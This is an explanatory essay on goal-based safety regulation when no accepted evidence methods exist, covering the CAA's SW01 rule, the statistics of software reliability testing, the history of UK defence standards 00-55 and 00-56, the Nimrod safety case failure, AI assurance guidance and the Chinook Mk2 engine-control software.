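# How goal-based safety regimes cope when no accepted evidence methods yet exist

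## Goal-based safety rules and the limits of testing

Governments regulate hazardous industries in two main ways. Prescriptive regulation specifies the measures a company must take. Goal-based regulation sets a safety outcome and leaves the company to choose how to reach it and how to prove that it has. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to stop people falling over, which a fence, a warden or a diverted path might each achieve.

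An inspector can check the height of a cliff-top rail with a tape measure. To check the goal of preventing falls, somebody has to argue that the chosen safeguard works for the people who actually walk there, in fog and after dark, and somebody else has to find the argument convincing. This is easy enough for cliffs, but much harder for a new technology whose ways of failing nobody has yet catalogued.

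### Why Britain moved towards goals

Britain turned to goal-based safety rules after Lord Robens's committee on workplace safety reported in 1972. The 1990 Cullen inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster supported the same change. Penny and colleagues, from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, and the consultancy Adelard, take several criticisms of prescriptive rules from those reports. A company that carries out the prescribed measures has met its legal duty, so if the measures are insufficient and an accident follows, the fault seems to lie with the rules and whoever wrote them. Responsibility shifts to the regulator, although the law places it on the company. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they help little with a novel design and may make it more dangerous. And because they require what was best practice when they were written,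 they eventually stop companies from adopting anything better.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made goals the normal form of British safety law. *Innovation in regulation*, a 2017 paper by the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, says the Act is based on the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. Some prescriptive limits survive, and the Executive can grant exemptions from them. One exemption let the gas network company SGN supply homes in Oban for a year with gas outside the legal specification, to find out whether the gas caused problems such as extra carbon monoxide. This let SGN collect the evidence that a permanent change would need.

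The flexibility of goal-based rules has a drawback. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study for the American pipeline regulator, points out that flexible rules are hard to defend after a disaster, because operators may have complied perfunctorily or unevenly. Incident statistics are little help in judging the rules, because catastrophes are so rare that a decade without one is possible under good or bad rules. The same statistical problem applies to a single machine, as discussed below.

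### What a duty holder has to show

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk and for showing that it has done so. In Britain the usual standard is that the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means the duty holder must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A regulator may also set a ceiling on tolerable risk, so that the risk must be both below the ceiling and ALARP. Both tests require an estimate of the risk, and ALARP also requires an estimate of how much each extra precaution would reduce it.

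The duty holder usually demonstrates safety with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case links a claim to evidence through an argument. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) gives the example of a computer that processes radar data for air traffic controllers. ("COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf.) The claim is that the computer will misplace an aircraft by between two and ten nautical miles no more than six times in 10,000 hours. The evidence might be the log of a long test run. The argument must then give reasons to think that the test traffic resembled real traffic, that the tested version is the one in the control centre, and that the testers would have noticed a misplaced aircraft. If any of these is untrue, the log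 is very weak evidence for the claim. The guidance also warns against the vaguer claim that the computer will not "corrupt" radar data, since nobody can test for corruption without first defining it.

A regulator can spare duty holders much of this work by agreeing a means of compliance, a method it accepts in advance as enough to show that a system meets a requirement. Duty holders may normally propose a different method. But a regulator can agree a means of compliance only where people already know roughly what works.

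### SW01, a goal-based rule for software

The CAA's rule for the software in air traffic systems, known as SW01, shows what a goal-based rule looks like in detail. Penny and colleagues describe the draft. The CAA published the rule in December 2002 as part of CAP 670, its rulebook for air traffic services, to which it was still adding new means of compliance in 2023 (the supplement is the Civil Aviation Authority's *ATM Regulatory Compliance and Interoperability* (2023)). The draft's overall objective was that arguments and evidence should show the risks of the software to be tolerable and ALARP. A safe system was therefore not sufficient: the provider of the air traffic service also had to have the evidence. Four assurance objectives divided up the task:

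- Configuration consistency: all the evidence comes from one known version of the software and its data.
- Requirements validity: the software safety requirements correctly state what is necessary and sufficient for safety in the whole system.
- Requirements traceability: each safety requirement leads to an identifiable part of the design and code, and the software's other functions do not upset safety.
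- Requirements satisfaction: the software does what its safety requirements demand, and the evidence for this deserves sufficient confidence.

The current text, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019), makes freedom from interference a separate, fifth objective. It requires only that risk be tolerable, not that it be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and does not specify how the provider should produce its evidence.

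SW01 distinguishes direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which gives reasons to trust the direct evidence. For example, a test result is direct evidence, while a record that competent people independent of the designers ran the test with verified tools is backing evidence. Both kinds can come from testing, experience in service or analysis, including static analysis (examining code without running it).

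The amount of evidence needed depends on what is at stake. The draft has five assurance evidence levels, and the provider assigns one to each safety requirement, subject to the regulator's agreement. In the 2019 guidance, testing alone can support a functional requirement at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 upwards, analysis must provide the main argument, supported by testing, and at level 5 the evidence should include a proof that the software meets its timing requirements. Penny and colleagues wanted the level to reflect more than the severity of an accident. They thought a strained project with inexperienced contractors and a complex requirement should face more scrutiny than a small repeat job by an experienced firm. However, they could not find what they considered an acceptable way to write this into the rule.

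For the higher levels, SW01 also expects a second, independent argument with its own direct and backing evidence. One reason is that a deeper argument has more places to overlook something. The other is that a single kind of evidence can "run out of steam" before it reaches the target, and the four give testing as their example.

Parts of the British defence standards had already been goal-based for several years, and some contractors still struggled to put together a reasonable argument or convincing evidence. Safety specialists were scarce, and those hired from outside might not know the sector or the product. Many companies treated safety as an addition to the finished design, so the specialists had to justify choices they could no longer influence. Often the evidence did not exist. Off-the-shelf components came with little proof of their integrity, and nobody had recorded how many hours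 earlier versions had run, so contractors could not calculate a failure rate from a list of past faults. The underlying difficulty was that contractors were used to documenting their efforts, while SW01 required them to show how the product behaved.

The problem persisted after the draft stage. In the 2010 edition of its guidance, first issued in 2008, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reported that everyone agreed with SW01's principles but that service providers were "unclear how to address the objectives". It therefore offered a means of compliance for one class of product, simple off-the-shelf equipment such as modems and network switches. A table awards points for test results, service history, design information, development process and the supplier's credibility. For equipment with the less demanding targets, the provider needs 100 points for integrity and another 100 for function.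 Providers cannot use the method for equipment with a target stricter than one failure in 100,000 hours. The CAA acknowledged that the points were subjective and based on good practice as of 2005, and it planned to make them objective in stages. Even for equipment as simple as a modem, an agreed method arrived almost six years after the duty.

### How long a test has to run

The ceiling has a statistical basis. Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is

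$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Now suppose that it does run for $T$ hours without failing. The true rate is still unknown, but high rates have become hard to believe, since a system with a high rate would probably have failed. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

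A run of $T$ hours without a failure thus supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below $3/T$. Supporting a target rate of $\lambda$ at the same confidence requires $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. SW01's guidance also calls for 95% confidence where the main argument rests on statistical testing.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One copy on test | 100 copies on test |
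|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10,000 hours (the radar example) | 5,000 | 7 months | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

A determined developer with many copies of a system could still test for a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, but nobody could test for one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one in a billion as the most familiar requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. The requirement is this strict because risk adds up across a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, that rate leaves roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system, and an airliner has many critical systems.

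The table understates the difficulty of testing in several ways. A single failure during the run raises the bound from $3/T$ to about $4.7/T$. Repairing the software may introduce a new fault, so much of the testing has to be repeated. The bound also assumes that the test conditions match those in service. Finally, a system that exactly meets its target has only a 5% chance of completing $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it must be almost sixty times better than the target.

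The point at which testing stops being useful depends partly on budget, and published figures differ. Penny and colleagues found tests convincing up to a mean time between failures of about 100,000 hours. The Civil Aviation Authority put the limit at one failure in 10,000 hours and asked for knowledge of the design for systems that had to be more reliable.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

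*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the known ways of avoiding these numbers. Butler and Finelli first explain why software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a program is either correct or incorrect. The inputs arrive at random, and if each has a small, constant chance of hitting a fault, then over many inputs the failures follow almost exactly the exponential law used above. If that chance varies with time, the tester has to estimate a whole curve and needs even more data.

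If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

One hope was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's improvement as its developers remove faults. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which the failure probability of one program had fallen from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as its developers removed bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the aviation target. The line reached the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment,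 the figures were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing would take this long even if the line stayed straight across some twelve orders of magnitude, which is the model's boldest assumption.

Another hope was redundancy. Engineers get very reliable hardware out of mediocre parts by running several in parallel, and the software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program and take the majority result. If each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours, provided the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program were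 each run on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving independence for a particular system means measuring how often its versions fail together. That rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it runs into the same problem as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli found an exception: 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the target if it receives an input only once a month and a tester can run through its inputs very quickly. This does not help with flight controls, which take ten inputs a second or more. For such systems, they saw a choice between two options they disliked, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment.

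Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts from a particular kind of ignorance (every failure rate equally plausible) and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure should put the chance of a further $t$ clean hours at

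$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. Under the same prior, the 95% bound on the failure rate is again $3/t_0$, so the result does not depend on whether the analysis is Bayesian or frequentist.

An observer may already have some confidence in a system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system will more likely than not last a million hours. In their most favourable example, the observer must already give it a 46% chance of lasting that long, so almost none of the final confidence comes from the test.

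The belief therefore has to rest on other evidence, and they considered several kinds. One is a good development process. But if a method has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, and few methods had even that record. They also considered formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving that code meets its specification. A proof might contain a mistake, though better tools could largely fix that. The more serious problem was that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they estimated that it would not help enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

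### What later work on prior evidence adds

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their message still valid, with amendments. Cheap computing had made very long simulated test runs possible, so the main doubt was no longer about the number of hours but about whether the test apparatus could be trusted, especially the simulator and the program that checks the results. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though others often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They put more weight than before on the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software contains no relevant fault at all, because good practice and proof bear on that chance more directly than on any particular failure rate.

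Statisticians have since worked out how to use such beliefs without overstating them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior probabilities that the evidence justifies. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with those probabilities. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic forecast, and the assessor then decides whether even that forecast is acceptable.

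In a limiting case of their formula, an assessor has grounds for a 90% belief that the software is perfect and assumes nothing about the other 10%. If the software then handles $k$ demands without failing, the worst-case chance that it handles another $k$ is 97%, against 50% for the ignorant observer above, so prior evidence can make a real difference. But if the software will face a thousand times as many demands in service as it did on test, the worst-case chance of no failures in service is 90.1%. The test has added only a tenth of a percentage point to the assessor's initial 90%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether that 90% was justified.

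The usual calculations treat each test as independent of the last, but a program that handles one input correctly will often handle the next, similar one too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a nuclear plant's protection system as their example and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that where the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate, because the assessor cannot rule out that the runs point to a system that is not quite good enough. The practical advice is to gather enough other evidence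 before testing starts.

### A duty without an agreed method

Regulators have dealt with this problem in different ways. As Littlewood and Strigini read it in 1993, civil aviation kept its very low target failure rate but certified software on good development practice, because nobody could demonstrate the rate. The British nuclear industry's guidelines instead barred safety cases from assuming that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate equipment. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini listed three other options: deploying the system with limited confidence, keeping it out of service, or setting a less stringent requirement for its early life and openly defending that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

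These answers developed around technologies that regulators already knew fairly well. Goal-based rules are harder to apply when a technology is new to everyone. The duty holder must still show, before the system enters service, that the risk is tolerable or ALARP, but the duty holder and regulator have not agreed on any method of showing it. Affordable testing cannot demonstrate that the system meets the target, and there is too little experience of similar systems to justify a strong prior belief that it does.

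## British defence software standards from 1991 to today

The British Ministry of Defence has tried both prescriptive and goal-based rules for software whose failure rate it could not measure. In 1991 it told suppliers which methods to use. In 2004 it dropped those instructions and let suppliers argue for safety in whatever way they could. Since 2009 it has been adding detail again, but this detail is different from what it removed.

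These rules are Defence Standards, which bind a supplier when a contract cites them. Defence Standard 00-55 deals with safety-related software, and Defence Standard 00-56 deals with the safety of whole systems, including any software in them. (The latest issues add a zero, as 00-055 and 00-056.)

| Date | Standard | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | 00-55 (interim) | Formal methods for safety-critical software |
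| August 1997 | 00-55 Issue 2 | Required methods and a software safety case |
| December 2004 | 00-56 Issue 3 (interim) | A safety case, by any suitable method |
| June 2007 | 00-56 Issue 4 | The same, in clearer wording |
| December 2014 | 00-55 Issue 3 (interim) | Separate requirements for software again |
| April 2016 | 00-55 Issue 4 | The same, with an annex on adopting civil standards |
| October 2023 | 00-056 Part 1 Issue 8 | A safety case, with requirements tailored in a matrix |

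### Compulsory formal methods

The ministry began writing 00-55 in the 1980s because no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defence equipment, the defence minister Tim Sainsbury told Parliament in April 1989 (Hansard, 1989). Earlier that month he had left open how far formal methods would be compulsory until the ministry had consulted on a draft. By October the drafts had gone out widely in Britain and abroad, and NATO was using them as sources for its own guidelines, another minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). The ministry started the companion standard, 00-56, slightly later, in early 1989, to put 00-55 in context, starting from a large defence contractor's existing procedures, according to *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*.

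The interim 00-55 of April 1991 required suppliers of safety-critical software to specify its behaviour formally, prove that the software met the specification and run static analysis on the code. A formal specification might state, in logical notation, that a weapon can release only when the arming switch is on and the aircraft is in the air. A proof then establishes that no path through the program breaks that condition. Proof appealed to the regulator because it covers every input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Littlewood and Strigini warned, however, that a proof is only as good as the specification.

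Industry's main objection was that the methods were not ready. Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, describes a controversy that began with the 1989 draft and was largely about the central place it gave to formal methods. The critics were right that experience was limited, since program proof was still rare outside universities when Barroca and McDermid (1992), in *Formal Methods*, looked for industrial examples. The most notable they found were at Rolls-Royce and Associates and at the Darlington nuclear reactor in Canada. Staff on both projects reported that formal methods had helped, but Barroca and McDermid, who favoured the methods, conceded that it is hard to isolate what makes a project succeed. The ministry relied on such examples when it made formal methods compulsory across what Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, called a large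 and influential sector of British industry.

The methods turned out to be usable. The first system whose developers tried to meet every requirement of the interim standard was SHOLIS, a shipboard computer that advises the crew on whether a helicopter can operate safely. Its developers report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) that they carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and proved some 9,000 small theorems about the code. Proof at the specification stage found faults more efficiently than the best phase of testing. But the software came from Praxis, a firm that specialised in such work, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary contractor could have done the same. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004) found that formality had been largely beneficial where industry had adopted it, but Amey also worked for Praxis,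 and the firms that adopted formal methods were presumably those best equipped to use them.

In August 1997 the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim standard with *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). The new issue still required formal methods. Its contents list also includes sections on a software safety case, safety plans, record-keeping, reviews and audits. Suppliers were therefore already writing safety arguments under a prescriptive standard seven years before the ministry made the argument the main requirement.

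### From methods to arguments

Prescribing a development process relies on the inference that a good process produces safe software. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly pointed out in *Software Safety Arguments* that suppliers showed their software was fit for use mainly by citing the standard they had followed. The evidence for that inference was poor. By the mid-1990s there were more than 250 software engineering standards, most written in a way that made it impossible to find out whether they worked.

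Off-the-shelf software made this difficulty a practical problem. Suppose a supplier wants to use a commercial operating system that has run for years in thousands of installations. Its vendor wrote it without a formal specification and may not release the source code. The supplier cannot redevelop it by the approved process, so it does not comply with a rule about process, however well it has behaved. Under a rule about outcomes, the supplier can at least offer as evidence the service record, some extra tests and a design that limits the damage if the operating system crashes.

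McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, attributes the pressure for change to industry's experience with the existing standards and to a general review of standards by the ministry. This pressure led to Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes Issue 3 as moving away from mandating specific processes and allowing more flexibility, "especially for systems using COTS components". Hamilton also expected difficulty, because suppliers and buyers would both have to learn how to make and judge safety claims. Kelly, McDermid and Weaver also discussed the change in 2005, in *Goal-Based Safety Standards: Opportunities and Challenges*.

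Issue 4 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) clarified the wording and removed the interim label. Its mandatory part is 18 pages long and mentions software only when listing what a system may consist of. The contractor must produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but the standard does not require any programming language, proof or kind of test. The supporting evidence must be objective where possible, and it must be diverse so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole argument.

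The standard uses "duty holder" for a ministry official responsible for the system's safety, so the contractor writes the safety case on the official's behalf. The two must agree on the tolerability criteria, the strategy for obtaining diverse evidence and, finally, whether the evidence is sufficient. If they cannot agree on sufficiency, they must negotiate, with an independent party as arbitrator. The supplier can therefore choose only a method that the customer would accept, although goal-based rules are often described as leaving the method to the supplier.

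The standard defines "safe" as having been demonstrated to pose a low enough risk, so equipment without that demonstration is not safe in the contractual sense, even if it would never hurt anyone. The standard also requires the quantity and quality of evidence to match the system's potential risk, its complexity and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". This principle is sensible, but it means that the standard requires the most evidence for new technology, where people know least about how to produce it.

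### The guidance that followed

The Ministry of Defence issued the 2007 standard with an 82-page second part of non-mandatory advice, including a section on complex electronics. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues reported in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that clear guidance was still lacking on how to judge software's contribution to safety, and named the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter among the many projects in difficulty.

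The ministry responded in 2009 with two documents. *The MOD procurement guidance on software safety assurance* (Caseley and White, 2009) describes advice for the ministry's own buyers on assessing software evidence. The ministry also commissioned a fuller guide from a group at the University of York. This guide, the *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software*, appeared in August 2009, and its writers included Menon and Hawkins.

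Menon and colleagues deliberately chose not to prescribe techniques in the York guide, which they considered contrary to a goal-based approach, and concentrated on the argument. As under SW01, the argument must establish that the software safety requirements are valid, satisfied and traceable. It must also show that the software and its development are sound enough to make the evidence trustworthy, for instance that the program is free of basic errors such as division by zero. The guide provides five argument templates, which a supplier fills in with a project's claims and evidence.

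Its most useful idea is the "assurance deficit", a gap in knowledge that reduces confidence in a claim. Every software safety case has some. Under the guide, the supplier looks for them at each step of the argument and decides what to do about each one. For example, a hypothetical ship's crane has control software that runs on a bought-in operating system with no source code available. The supplier cannot rule out that the operating system sometimes delays the program that stops overloaded lifts. To judge how serious this is, the supplier works out how much the crane's safety depends on that program running on time, and then how much confidence the missing source code would add beyond the existing tests.

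If the gap hardly affects the claim about risk, the supplier can leave it alone. If it could undermine the whole claim, no saving justifies leaving it. Between these extremes, the supplier must pay for more information unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. This applies the reasoning of ALARP to knowledge instead of risk, so Menon and colleagues suggest the name ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable".

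Under the guide, a project with a serious gap that cannot be closed enters a "containment phase". Managers may add new assurance tasks, repeat part of the work, or accept the gap if the rest of the system can absorb the risk, as a mechanical overload cut-out might on the crane. If there is no strategy, they end the process and consider changing the circumstances in which the software will operate. This deals with missing evidence by restricting the software's use until the evidence is adequate.

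The method is weakest for new technology. To rank a deficit, the supplier has to estimate the effect of information that nobody has. Menon and colleagues suggest looking at what problems emerged when others filled the same gap on similar projects. The first project of its kind has no such precedents, so the supplier has to rely on expert judgement.

### The return of 00-55

The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and expected 00-56 to replace it as guidance for suppliers on software. Jolliffe (2014) writes in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that this "proved elusive despite a number of attempts". Meanwhile, 00-55 remained among the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry also wanted clarity and consistency in its own purchasing, so it decided to bring the standard back.

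An interim issue came out in December 2014. The military's air safety regulator, the MAA (2015), welcomed it within months because the combination of the two standards "now provides a clear requirement" for assuring safety-related programmable elements, which include programmable hardware as well as software. The regulator also proposed replacing a reference to 00-56 Issue 4 in its own airworthiness requirements.

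The new 00-55 keeps the old number but takes a different approach. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2016) includes a section on selecting and agreeing standards, an annex on adopting an "open standard" and another on risks unique to the military. Open standards are published ones that civil industry also uses, such as IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics. A supplier can therefore use a method that other industries have already developed and add whatever military use requires. An open standard may still need extra scrutiny in some areas, and the University of York's *Guidance on the Application of the Revised IEC 61508 to DS 00-56* (2011) had already identified off-the-shelf software as one of them for IEC 61508. The Ministry of Defence published a further issue, numbered 00-055, under the same title in 2021.

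The companion standard has become firmer too. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. A contractor may use another standard only if its safety requirements are equivalent and it yields equivalent evidence. Where it falls short, the contractor must write requirements to cover the shortfall.

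A requirement meant for a design project makes little sense in a contract for satellite time, so the Ministry of Defence tailors the list to each contract through a compliance matrix, a table showing which clauses apply. Its accompanying guidance includes a generic 24-page matrix and annexes on using open standards as an "acceptable means of compliance". Two of these annexes cover IEC 61508 and the American military standard MIL-STD-882E.

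### How much of a rulebook came back

Some of the evidence, though not all, supports reading this history as a failed experiment in which the ministry removed its rules and suppliers and assessors quietly wrote their own. People kept downloading a standard that no longer applied, York produced templates, and the ministry eventually restored a separate software standard and worded its safety requirements more like orders.

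But the ministry did most of the rebuilding itself. It commissioned the York guide, wrote its own advice for buyers and reissued 00-55. The download figures show that people wanted detailed instructions, but not how many suppliers built anything by following the old ones or whether assessors insisted on it. The 2007 standard already required contractors to supply a compliance matrix, so the matrix is not a late retreat from goals. The 2023 change gave everyone the same blank form.

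The guidance that came back also differs from the 1991 standard, which prescribed how to develop software. The later documents cover how to set out an argument, which established standards the ministry is likely to accept, and how to record any departures. Menon and colleagues state that an argument template cannot be declared sufficient in advance, since a gap that is negligible in one system may be intolerable in another. A contractor with a better idea can still propose it. The ministry seems to have kept the goal and gradually added agreed ways of meeting it, most of them borrowed from civil industries with more experience. This was possible because software was no longer new by 2014. The approach does not show a supplier what to do in the first years of a technology, when there is no civil standard to borrow.

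### Criticisms of goals and safety cases

Setting goals should produce better safety than prescribing methods if suppliers understand their products better than any official could and want to make them safe. But the freedom becomes a loophole if many suppliers lack the skill or would use it to save money. Which description fits suppliers better is partly a question of fact, but nobody has collected the data to settle it. The National Academies, the American body that includes the Transportation Research Board, advise regulators to choose a form of regulation that they have the resources to enforce and that firms have the capacity to follow. By that test the ministry moved to goals too early in 2004, since Hamilton was warning at the time that both sides still had to acquire the skills.

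A second criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe notice the evidence for that conclusion and explain away the rest. In Leveson's view, safety engineering adds value by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

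The defence standards answer Leveson's objection on paper, but how good the answer is depends on whether somebody with no stake in the result challenges the safety case. The 2007 issue calls for people to try to refute the case throughout the system's life, and the York guide requires an argument to include evidence of a search for counter-evidence. If data from service appears to contradict the case, the Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to investigate and, if the contradiction is real, to correct the system. However, this leaves much of the search to the organisation that wrote the case and wants it accepted. Under the 2007 issue, the ministry decides whether to require an independent safety auditor, who may be an employee of the contractor.

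The worst British example of this is the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2002 and 2005, under a ministry project team and with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

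According to the review, BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team and QinetiQ both failed to catch this. Haddon-Cave traced the failure largely to a shared belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became paperwork. This is very close to the bias Leveson describes, and having an independent adviser did not correct it.

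Haddon-Cave did not propose abolishing safety cases. He recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, having people who knew the aircraft write them in-house, and renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what might go wrong. Nimrod is also imperfect evidence about the 2004 reform, since work on its safety case began before Issue 3 existed. The people involved did have a method for finding the hazard, which was physical, because the aircraft were available and an engineer could have inspected the duct. But if three organisations could overlook a hazard that ordinary inspection would have revealed, they would have been no better placed with a technology that nobody knew how to inspect.

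After the review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and later the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety across all of defence and investigates accidents. According to a Ministry of Defence safety guide, the Defence Safety Authority is independent, and particular individuals are now responsible for the safe operation of systems.

### Artificial intelligence

No separate safety standard governs the purchase of military AI. The Ministry of Defence counts a software application among the products that 00-056 covers, so a contractor supplying an AI system under that standard must provide the same kind of safety case as one supplying a radar. Adopting a civil standard, the usual shortcut, helps less here because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. It lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it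 at all but the lowest of its four integrity levels. Under 00-056, the contractor must write the requirements to fill such a gap.

In November 2024 the ministry added an AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, directs the ministry's own staff and the armed forces, and it reaches suppliers through the contracts those people write. JSP 936 covers AI systems from development through use and turns the ministry's 2022 ethical principles for AI into duties. Each defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to answer for how it applies them. The policy is clearest about who must decide and what they must consider. It sets no test for whether a neural network is safe enough, and the ministry published the directive first, without the second part, where such policies normally give guidance. Issue 3 of 00-56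 had likewise imposed duties years before suppliers had usable advice on meeting them.

Some of the advice still comes from York, where Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote the 2009 guide, and colleagues published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) in 2021. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, training data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for the corresponding part of the safety case. A developer of an image classifier, for example, would have to argue that the training pictures include the weather and lighting in which the system will operate. AMLAS does not specify how many pictures are enough or what error rate is acceptable, so the developer must justify both and persuade the customer.

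## Two Chinook helicopters without accepted software evidence

The Ministry of Defence has twice taken delivery of a version of the Chinook transport helicopter whose software it could not show to be safe. It put the Mk2 into service in late 1993, although its own software assessors would not recommend it. It kept the Mk3, which arrived in 2001, in storage. Both decisions came before the ministry moved to goal-based rules in 2004, but those rules do not settle the question it faced in each case, which was what to do when the evidence is missing and the armed forces badly want the equipment.

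### Engine control by software

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown the Mk1 since 1980. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an official inquiry led by a retired judge, reports that an internal review in 1992 found unreliable systems, inadequate manuals and so many modifications that hardly any two aircraft matched. The ministry sent the helicopters back to Boeing in the United States, which rebuilt them to a common standard, the Mk2. The rebuild included a new engine controller, the Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC).

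When the pilot asks for more power, the FADEC software calculates how much fuel the engines need and signals the fuel system to deliver it. An engine can accelerate out of control with too much fuel and go out with too little. A hydro-mechanical system did this job on the Mk1. Pilots of the Mk2 had no mechanical control to fall back on, and the backup channel, the reversionary lane, was also software.

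Boeing's hazard analysis classed the software as safety-critical because "any malfunctions or design errors could have catastrophic effects". Boeing recommended writing it to the strictest level (level one) of DO-178, the civil aviation software standard. These details come from internal ministry memos of 1993 that appeared in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2*. The magazine campaigned for years on behalf of two pilots whom the RAF blamed for a later crash, so its commentary calls for more caution than the memos.

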